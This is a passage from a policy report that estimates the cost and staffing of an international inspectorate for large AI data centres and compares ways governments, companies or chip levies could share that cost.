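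CAISI's budget doesn't show what inspections would cost, because CAISI doesn't count chips, visit data centres on behalf of a treaty or search for hidden ones. A treaty that only capped FLOP wouldn't need most of CAISI's work. If the treaty also regulated what models can do, even a small testing team would add tens of millions of dollars a year to the cost of inspectors and equipment. Developing the tests would be the largest single expense, but IFP expects many of them to last for years without a major update, so some of the staff who develop them could later run them.

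## A worked budget for an AI compute inspectorate

Inspecting 300 large AI data centres four times a year would cost roughly €380 million a year, about 14 percent less than the IAEA's whole regular budget. We calculated this total and the others below for this report, using published figures and assumptions that readers can replace with their own. Conversions use a rate of $1.10 to the euro.

### How many sites there are

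The most detailed public count of AI data centres comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks them through satellite images, permits and company statements. It covers 99 sites with a combined IT power (the electricity their computing equipment can draw) of 15.7 gigawatts. Sites average 159 megawatts but range from under 50 to over 1,000. These are the five largest, with their computing power given as the equivalent number of H100 chips.

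| Site | IT power (MW) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they have 28 percent of the power Epoch tracks. Outside estimates of a site's size are uncertain, even for the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at only 946 megawatts.

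Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its list covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a likely range of 30 to 78 percent. If the missing sites were the same size on average, the total would be

99 / 0.45 = 220 sites

or between 127 and 330 using the ends of that range. The missing sites are probably smaller, so there should be more of them. If they are half the average size, the world total is about 340. However, some of the 99 are still under construction. A round figure of 300 is therefore reasonable.

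The total amount of computing matters too, because it limits how many sites can exceed a treaty's threshold. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, gives the tracked sites the equivalent of 13.9 million H100s in September 2026. At 45 percent coverage, the world had about

13.9 million / 0.45 = 31 million

This is nearly eight times the 4 million H100s in Baker and colleagues' example. If inspectors visited only sites with at least 100,000 H100s, they would have at most 310 to visit. MIRI's draft treaty requires continual monitoring at a threshold of 10,000, which would raise the maximum to 3,100.

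Most of the sites are in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the country's share of AI supercomputers at 75 percent, with China second. At that share, 225 of 300 sites would be American. Epoch's list has 15 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

Apollo's *More data centers in the US than in all other major countries* (2025) counts all data centres, and lists 5,426 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Euronews (2026) also reports that Germany and the United Kingdom rank ahead of China. These counts include small buildings that store files or run websites, so they are a poor measure of AI computing. A treaty's definition therefore matters a great deal, because one that included every data centre would cover 8,671 in the ten countries on Apollo's list.

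### The staffing formula

The number of inspectors depends on how much work there is and how many days a year each inspector can spend in the field:

inspectors = sites × visits a year × team size × days per visit / field days per inspector a year

In a first estimate using round numbers, teams of four inspectors visit each of the 300 sites four times a year, for five days at a time. Each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field and costs €250,000 a year. Multiplying the total cost of the inspectors by 2.5 allows for analysis, equipment and management.

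300 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 24,000 inspector-days

24,000 / 100 = 240 inspectors

240 × €250,000 × 2.5 = €150 million a year

The IAEA publishes its spending and activity for the same year, so we can check this budget against its costs. The spending figures below include voluntary contributions and come from the agency's summaries for 2022 (IAEA) and 2023 (IAEA).

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards spending | €178 million | €190 million |
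| Verification activities in the field | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,066 | 14,302 |
| Cost per activity | €59,800 | €60,600 |
| Cost per field day | €12,700 | €13,300 |

The first estimate comes to €6,250 per inspector-day. This is less than half of the IAEA's cost and a third below the OPCW's €9,400, even though the estimate sets each inspector's pay at about twice what the IAEA spends on an average employee. Some of the round numbers must be too optimistic.

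### Replacing the round numbers

The least realistic figure is the 100 field days a year per inspector. According to an IAEA brochure, the agency has over 275 inspectors, who spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 50 days each. Inspectors reportedly averaged about 80 days in 2016, but at that rate 275 inspectors would have spent 22,000 days in the field, well above the brochure's figure. At 50 days each, the AI inspectorate needs 480 inspectors instead of 240.

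The allowance for support is also too small. The IAEA's safeguards department had 848 staff in 2023, or about three for every inspector. If an inspector costs the agency its average of €127,000, everything else costs

190 − (275 × 0.127) = €155 million

155 million / 14,302 = about €10,800 per field day

The other assumptions are better supported. A visit of 20 inspector-days is close to the OPCW's average of 18 to 21 for its most sensitive chemical plants. It would also give inspectors time to check 3,200 randomly chosen chips, with each inspector checking 160 a day, or one every three minutes. A sample of that size would very probably reveal a fault that affects one chip in a thousand. A very large data centre needs no bigger sample, so a visit there need not take much longer.

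The estimate of €250,000 per inspector assumes a team made up half of ordinary inspectors, at the IAEA's €127,000 each, and half of AI specialists, at IFP's $350,000 each. The average is about €223,000, and ten trips a year would add roughly €20,000.

Four visits a year is a judgement. The IAEA averages 2.3 activities per site, but data centres change faster than nuclear plants, and owners can install thousands of chips between visits. With these corrections, the middle case costs

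inspectors: 480 × €250,000 = €120 million

support: 24,000 × €10,800 = €259 million

total: €379 million a year

The support figure uses 2023 prices. Adjusting it by the IAEA's own price increases would bring the total to about €400 million in 2026.

### Three cases

The low case covers one visit a year to each of the 50 largest sites, with no installed equipment. It needs 1,000 inspector-days and 20 inspectors. The formula gives a cost of about €16 million a year, which is probably too low because even a small inspectorate needs lawyers, managers and secure computers. IFP's limited version of CAISI, with about 57 staff, would cost $26 million.

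In the middle case, the inspectorate also installs cameras to show whether anyone removes chips between visits. With 20 cameras per site at the IAEA's price of about €30,000 each, they cost

300 × 20 × €30,000 = €180 million

The allowance for support should cover their upkeep and replacement.

The high case keeps two inspectors at every site day and night. They work eight-hour shifts, 220 days a year:

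300 × 2 × 3 × 365 / 220 = about 3,000 inspectors

That is ten inspectors for each site, compared with the 30 Americans who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk. The inspectors' pay comes to €750 million a year. Support costs stay at €259 million, assuming inspectors do much of the extra analysis on site.

The high case also puts a monitoring device on every server rack. A modern Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the world's AI computing would fit in about 170,000 such racks. At the price of an IAEA camera, used here as a stand-in, the devices would cost

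170,000 × €30,000 = €5.1 billion

If they last five years, replacing them costs another €1.0 billion a year.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Inspection | One visit a year | Four visits a year | Permanent presence |
| Inspectors | 20 | 480 | 3,000 |
| Capital cost | No installed equipment | €180 million | €5.3 billion |
| Yearly cost | €16 million | €379 million | €2.0 billion |

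The cost of devices depends heavily on the type of chip. According to Globaia, Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei in China has 213,211 H20 chips, which have much less computing power than Nvidia's best. CoreWeave's site at Dalton, Georgia, has slightly more computing power with only 12,750 newer chips. A treaty that counted only computing power would treat the two sites alike, but Zhangbei would need far more devices.

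Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recommend continuous monitoring as the main method, with visits to investigate anomalies and routine visits to the most important sites. They studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The monitoring they propose would use sources such as power and chip-export data, which could be much cheaper than installing a device on every rack.

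Devices on racks would have to be cheap to save money overall. Suppose they let the inspectorate halve its visits in the middle case. At an average of €316,000 per visit, that would save at most

600 × €316,000 = €190 million a year

or €950 million over five years. The devices would therefore pay for themselves only if they cost less than about €5,600 per rack. The actual limit is lower, since the inspectorate would still need most of its support staff. A government might pay more anyway, because devices would also record what the chips do between visits.

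### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption of the middle case at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 50 to 3,100 | €63 million to €3.9 billion |
| Inspector-days per visit | 4.6 (IAEA average) to 70 (ten people for a week) | €87 million to €1.3 billion |
| Visits per site a year | 1 to 12 | €95 million to €1.1 billion |
| Support per inspector-day | Half to double the IAEA's | €250 million to €638 million |
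| Cost of an inspector | €127,000 to €455,000 | €320 million to €477 million |
| Field days per inspector | 110 to 50 | €314 million to €379 million |

The number of sites has by far the largest effect, and it depends mainly on the threshold that governments choose. The top of its range is somewhat exaggerated, because there can't be 3,100 sites above 10,000 H100s unless nearly all are close to that size. Small sites might also need shorter visits. Even so, lowering the threshold could raise the cost more than any later decision by the inspectorate's managers.

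Andersson Sundén and colleagues say IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000, whereas senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Spending $1 million a year on every inspector would raise the middle-case budget to about €695 million, which is still less than double. The difficulty would be political, since governments that refuse the IAEA an adjustment for inflation are unlikely to approve such salaries.

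### Data centres compared with nuclear plants

The middle case costs €316,000 per visit, about five times the IAEA's €60,600, mostly because the visits are longer. A visit takes 20 field days in the AI estimate, compared with an average of 4.6 for an IAEA activity. Per field day, the AI inspectorate costs only 19 percent more, because of higher pay.

The comparison has two weaknesses. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA counts calendar days, some of which may not involve a full day of checking. The IAEA's total also includes voluntary contributions, and without them the cost per activity would fall to about €52,000. But an AI inspectorate would still need money for the kind of equipment that donors give the IAEA.

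A data centre could be cheaper to inspect than a nuclear site. The IAEA sends samples to its own laboratories and 26 others (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). It also has to protect inspectors from radiation and measure material that it can't count. Chips, by contrast, have serial numbers and sit in similar racks. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes that companies give a central authority a confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. Inspectors could then check a sample of the hardware against the list.

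Travel might also cost less than it does for the IAEA, whose sites are spread around the world. Three-quarters of the compute sites would be in one country, many of them close together, so a team could visit several on one trip. Software could save time as well. The IAEA has approved software that analyses camera images at seven facilities in Canada, and this substantially reduces the time inspectors spend reviewing the images.

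On the other hand, inspectors would also have to check what the chips are computing, which requires specialists and secure computers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspectors may have to judge whether an AI system's abilities are dangerous, which is harder than determining whether a banned chemical is present. They expect AI to change every six to 24 months. The OPCW still largely uses procedures from 1997, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its methods and retraining its staff.

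Some data centres would be awkward to enter. xAI, for example, occupies only part of a building in Atlanta, according to Globaia, so inspectors would need access to its chips without seeing those of other tenants. Inspecting a data centre would probably cost more per visit than inspecting an average nuclear site, at least in the first years, though a simple hardware count could eventually become cheaper.

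### Compared with investment in AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This includes some spending that has nothing to do with AI, but it gives a sense of scale. The middle case costs $417 million a year, or

417 / 725,000 = 0.06 percent

The four companies would invest that much in about five hours. In the high case, the inspectorate would cost 0.3 percent of the companies' investment each year, plus 0.8 percent once for the equipment.

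Inspection would also cost little compared with building a site. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, an average tracked site costs about $6 billion to build. Inspecting it four times a year would cost $1.4 million, about as much as a 100-megawatt site loses from one day's delay in opening. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a projected cost of more than $100 billion for one Microsoft site, Fairwater, when complete, which would be enough to pay for the middle case for 240 years.

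The industry could therefore easily afford the inspectors. The bill is much larger relative to what governments now spend on verification, since the middle case costs more than twice the IAEA's regular safeguards budget.

### Start-up, secret sites and growth

These totals assume a fully staffed inspectorate, which would take years to build. It would need 480 inspectors, compared with about 275 at the IAEA. If each needed a year of training, the inspectorate would spend €120 million on their pay before they carried out a full year of visits. If it also limited employment to seven years, as the OPCW does, it would then have to replace about 69 people a year and spend another €17 million a year on trainees. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW already loses experienced staff because of the limit.

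The estimate also excludes the cost of searching for secret data centres. Epoch looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images, but it says some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious external cooling. Its list probably omits more than half of the world's AI computing, even though most of the owners aren't trying to hide anything, and data centres that a government was trying to hide would be harder to find.

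An inspectorate could begin the search cheaply with public information, though following up suspicious sites would cost more. Krawec suggests a database of news reports, patents, company announcements and shipping records, which researchers could start without any government's permission. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining a similar database.

Growth could make the budget outdated within a year. Globaia's figures show the IT power of the tracked sites rising from 5.3 gigawatts in September 2025 to 13.3 a year later, with 27.9 projected for September 2027. Their computing power grows even faster because newer chips are more efficient, and should triple to the equivalent of 43.4 million H100s in that last year. If the threshold stayed at 100,000 H100s and Epoch still covered 45 percent of the world total, the largest possible number of sites would rise from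 310 to

43.4 million / 0.45 / 100,000 = about 960

Visiting that many sites four times a year would cost €1.2 billion.

The number of sites will probably rise more slowly, because companies are also building larger ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But if the number of sites did triple while members held the budget at zero nominal growth, the inspectorate could visit each site only about once a year instead of four times.

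## Ways to share the cost of an AI inspectorate

If an AI inspectorate had a budget of €150 million a year, the United States would pay between about €23 million and €132 million of it, depending on how governments shared the cost. That budget is the first, round-number estimate for inspecting 300 sites. The corrected estimate was about two and a half times as large, and using it would raise every amount below in proportion.

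The table uses the Netherlands as an example of a middle-sized state. All amounts are in millions of euros a year.

| Who pays | United States | China | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members, on the UN scale | 33 | 30 | 1.9 |
| All members, by AI compute on their territory | 108 | 15 | 0.4 |
| The United States and China, half each | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| The inspected state, by number of sites | 112.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
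| Companies, by chips owned | 106.5 or more | about 8 | close to 0 |
| Buyers of new chips, through a levy | 117 | less than 15 | 0.4 |
| The largest investors in AI, through a levy | 132 | 18 | 0 |
| Each side, for its own inspectors | 22.5 | 127.5 | 0 |

### The United Nations scale

The UN scale starts from each country's national income, averaged over three-year and six-year periods. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) then lowers the shares of states with heavy debts or low incomes per person. No state pays more than 22 percent of the total, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 percent each. Governments already accept this method, so it would be the quickest to adopt.

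It would also leave states other than the United States and China paying 58 percent of the budget, or €87 million, although most of them have no large AI data centre. They would benefit if the limits made AI safer, but they might reasonably object to paying more than the two countries with most of the chips.

One possible compromise is the model used for the UN's peacekeeping budget, in which the five permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge. According to the United Nations, the surcharge raised the American share to 26.16 percent and the Chinese share to 23.79 percent in 2025. An AI treaty could put a similar surcharge on the states with the most compute. At the peacekeeping rates, the United States would pay €39.2 million and China €35.7 million.

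A country's share on the UN scale can change sharply. China's rose by 4.75 percentage points in the latest revision (The Japan Times, 2024), which would have added €7.1 million to its bill for AI inspections. Each member's share also depends on which countries join. The United States never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so the other members pay more than their UN shares. Algeria's share, for example, rises from 0.087 to 0.113 percent (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2025). A similar proportional increase would raise the Dutch bill for AI inspections to about €2.5 million, though a compute treaty without the United States would leave out most of the sites.

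### Shares based on AI compute

Dues could instead follow the amount of AI compute in each country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the whole European Union below 5 percent. If EU countries held compute in proportion to their UN dues, the Dutch share would be at most

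5 × 1.298 / 22.2 = 0.29 percent

or €0.4 million. The Netherlands would pay about a fifth of what it owes on the UN scale.

Governments would first have to agree on what to count. The next table shows how much this matters for China.

| Measure | China's share | China's bill (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owned by Chinese companies | just over 5 percent | about 8 |
| Compute delivered to China since 2022 | about 10 percent | 15 |
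| The same, plus compute rented abroad | about 13 percent | 20 |
| Performance of AI computing clusters in May 2025 | 15 percent | 22.5 |
| Number of AI chips received | 18 percent | 27 |

The ownership figure, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leaves out smuggled chips. These may have made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, but Epoch's estimate of the smuggled amount ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips instead of computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful.

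Renting compute abroad makes it unclear which country should pay. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an IFP estimate that China would get about 24 percent of its compute from data centres abroad by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. If a Chinese company trains a model on American chips in Malaysia, Malaysia would pay under a formula based on location, and China would pay under one based on use. The use-based formula would be hard to apply because cloud companies rarely disclose their customers.

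Even China's total compute is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100 equivalents and claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as a lower bound. An inspectorate's chip register would remove much of this uncertainty. But because dues would depend on chip counts, states would have a financial reason to dispute the counts, and a state that hid chips from the inspectors would pay less.

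Shares based on AI compute would also change faster than shares based on national income. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's data, says the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new AI compute from 2022 to 2024 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. On a €150 million budget, the difference would be at least €22 million a year. Averaging over several years, as the UN does with income, would smooth the changes.

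### Equal halves

Argentina and Brazil have paid equally for a joint nuclear inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), since 1991. Its budget was about $5 million in 2015, according to ABACC's *Annual Report* (2017). ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities in 2025.

Equal halves cost the smaller partner more. On the UN scale, Argentina's share is 0.490 percent and Brazil's 1.411 percent. If the two divided ABACC's $5 million in those proportions, Argentina would pay

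5 × 0.490 / (0.490 + 1.411) = $1.3 million

instead of $2.5 million. In return it gets equal standing. An Argentine and a Brazilian official share each of the agency's technical sectors. CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation* attributes ABACC's survival partly to this symmetry, and partly to continuity among its technical staff and a shared interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race. It also notes that Argentines often worry about Brazilian dominance of joint bodies, and suggests that financing formulas should address this.

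China might accept the same bargain. It would pay €75 million, five times its bill under the compute formula, but it could insist on half the senior posts, and most of the money would go towards inspecting American sites.

If the United States and China each paid half, either could stop half of the inspections by not paying. ABACC has never operated between two rivals as hostile as these. Other states would pay nothing but would have little say, even when inspectors needed to enter data centres on their territory.

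### Charging whoever is inspected

If the inspected state paid, each of the 300 sites would cost its government

€150 million / 300 = €500,000 a year

The United States, with about 225 sites, would pay €112.5 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among more than 60 very large ones. At the same share, China would have about 15 of the 300 sites and pay €7.5 million, but the true number is probably higher because Chinese sites are harder to find from outside. The Netherlands would pay €0.5 million if it had one such site.

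Governments could pass these bills on to the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges by the hour for licence reviews and inspections and adds an annual fee for its other costs. Congress still decides the budget, and the fees go to the Treasury. The NRC therefore can't spend more by raising its fees, and no company can cut the NRC's budget by threatening to withhold a fee.

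A two-part fee would also suit data centres. In the €150 million budget, inspectors cost €60 million and everything else €90 million. Spread over 1,200 visits a year and the equivalent of 31 million H100s, that gives

visits: €60 million / 1,200 = €50,000 each

annual fee: €90 million / 31 million = €2.90 per H100

A site with 100,000 H100s would pay about €490,000 a year, and Colossus 2, with 1,475,000, would pay about €4.5 million. The annual fee would have to be somewhat higher, because sites too small to inspect would not pay for their chips.

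If fees depended only on chips owned, a few companies would pay most of the money. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they would pay €106.5 million, an average of about €21 million each. They could easily afford it, but they would have a reason to lobby for fewer visits, and they have more influence over the US government than most foreign states do.

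The NRC's arrangement works because one legislature controls both the budget and the power to collect fees. A treaty body would have to rely on each government to bill its own companies. A safer treaty would make each state owe the money, whether or not its companies had paid. Each government could then choose whether to raise it through fees or general taxation.

### A levy on chips or investment

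A chip levy would have very few collection points. Nvidia supplies more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report also says that world capacity has reached 17.1 million H100 equivalents and has grown 3.3-fold a year. That is lower than the 31 million estimated from Epoch's later data, but it gives a cautious figure for the levy:

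added in a year: 17.1 − (17.1 / 3.3) = 11.9 million

€150 million / 11.9 million = €12.60 per H100

For a $30,000 chip, the fee would be less than 0.05 percent of the price. It would also cover smuggled chips, since Nvidia would pay it before smugglers bought them. China would have to collect the fee from Huawei, its main chipmaker. If China refused, the inspectorate would lose little money at first, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

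Governments could tax investment instead. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection of $764 billion in capital spending by five American companies in 2026 and $102 billion by four Chinese ones. The rate needed to raise €150 million, or $165 million, is

165 million / 866 billion = 0.019 percent

The American companies would pay €132 million and the Chinese ones €18 million. The rate would be slightly lower if other investors paid as well, since Epoch AI estimates worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

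Both levies tie the inspectorate's income to new purchases, while much of its work concerns chips that are already installed. If investment collapsed, so would the inspectorate's income, just when owners were selling used chips to new buyers. In a boom, a fixed rate would bring in more than the inspectors could use, as the levy on Iraqi oil did. Members could avoid a surplus by setting the budget first and adjusting the rate every year, but then they would be arguing about the budget again.

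### Each side pays for its own inspectors

If the United States and China inspected each other at the same cost per site, the country with fewer data centres would pay more. China would pay €112.5 million to inspect 225 American sites, and the United States would pay €7.5 million to inspect 15 Chinese ones. Splitting the cost of inspecting the 60 sites in other countries equally would add €15 million to each country's bill.

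The United States and China would probably agree on equal inspection quotas, as in New START. Without quotas, hosting a full Chinese inspection programme could cost the United States more than €225 million a year, which is more than the entire example budget. This assumes that receiving inspectors costs at least twice as much as sending them, as in the START estimates. A middle-sized state would pay nothing but would have to rely on what the two powers chose to tell it.

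### What AI proposals say about money

Researchers have written far more about how to verify an AI agreement than about who should pay. Baker and colleagues suggest government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as sources of research funding. These could help develop a monitoring device, but an American military agency is an unlikely source of money for inspectors whom China has to trust. Harack and colleagues say some agreements would need major investment in verification infrastructure, but they don't specify in their summary who would provide it.

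The clearest suggestion is Avellar's proposal that the government, the exporter or an accredited outside auditor could carry out the checks for American export controls. Avellar favours a large role for private companies because the responsible agency is short of money. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. One could work for export controls, because the United States sets the rules and is the only party that has to accept the auditors. Under a treaty, the other side would have to accept them too.

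### When a company pays its auditor

AI companies have begun to accept outside checks in the United States. Illinois's audit law of July 2026 is legally binding, while the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reports that the accord provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to have outside evaluators work inside their companies.

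If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the company could hire someone more lenient the next year without ever asking for a false report. Embedded evaluators may face a further problem, because they also depend on the company for access to its systems, and would still do so if someone else paid them.

Companies could pay into a pooled fund, with a regulator choosing the auditor and setting the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors falsely reported that pollution was just under the legal limit. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported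 more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment is encouraging, but auditing AI companies would be harder than measuring smoke. Few people can judge an advanced model, and many of them have worked for the companies or may want to. Assigning auditors at random does little if every auditor hopes for a job at the same three firms. A waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

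Letting a regulator choose the auditor creates a different problem in a treaty, because China would have little reason to trust an auditor the American government had picked to check an American company. An international inspectorate would have to choose the auditors itself, or at least repeat a random sample of their checks.

The new American arrangements will give some evidence of how independent such auditors can be. An auditor reporting a serious fault and keeping its contract would be a good sign, but outsiders would learn very little from a series of clean reports.

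### Protection against non-payment

The formula for sharing the cost also determines how large a reserve the inspectorate would need in case its largest payer stopped paying. To cover a full year without that payer's contribution, it would need €33 million under the UN scale, €75 million under equal halves and €108 million under the compute formula.

**Payment in advance.** Members could pay each year's dues a year early, so that money arriving ten months late would still come in time. They would pay twice in the first year, which would cost the United States €66 million on the UN scale. If a government refused to pay at all, advance payment would only delay the shortage by a year.

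**A larger reserve.** The UN raises its reserve from members' advances, as the IAEA does. A state with a share of 0.005 percent has advanced $12,500, according to the United Nations, so the whole fund comes to

12,500 / 0.00005 = $250 million

This is about 26 days of the UN's regular budget for 2026. An AI inspectorate would need a much larger fund relative to its budget. A fund that size could encourage governments to pay late, because they would know that inspections would continue without their money.

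**An endowment.** If members invested a lump sum and earned 3 percent a year above inflation, they would need

€150 million / 0.03 = €5 billion

That is about what the nine American and Chinese companies in the Goldman Sachs projection invest in two or three days. An endowment would give the inspectorate the most independence, but governments would probably refuse because they could no longer cut its budget if it performed badly. €150 million a year might also soon be too little, because the number of data centres is growing quickly.

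**Multi-year budgets.** Members could approve three years of spending at once, to match the period of the UN scale. This would let managers hire and train inspectors with more confidence. But many parliaments vote on spending every year, so an approved budget would not guarantee the money. A three-year budget could also leave the inspectorate with too few inspectors if the number of sites tripled during that period.

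**Caps on one payer's share.** A cap limits the damage when a large payer stops paying, but it conflicts with charging states by their share of compute. Suppose no state could pay more than 25 percent of the budget. The United States would pay €37.5 million instead of €108 million. Redistributing the difference would push China over the cap too, so it would pay €37.5 million instead of €15 million. The remaining states, which together have 18 percent of the compute, would have to cover the other half of the budget, and their combined bill would rise from €27 million to €75 million. A cap therefore suits the UN scale much better than charges based on compute.

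**Loss of rights.** Large debtors can usually avoid losing their vote at the IAEA, so an AI treaty would need a penalty they care about more. The treaty could suspend a late payer's right to request inspections in other countries or see the results, while still requiring it to admit inspectors to its own data centres. This would give the United States and China a reason to pay, since each would join mainly to learn what the other was doing. But a government that could no longer see the results might stop admitting inspectors, which would breach the treaty.
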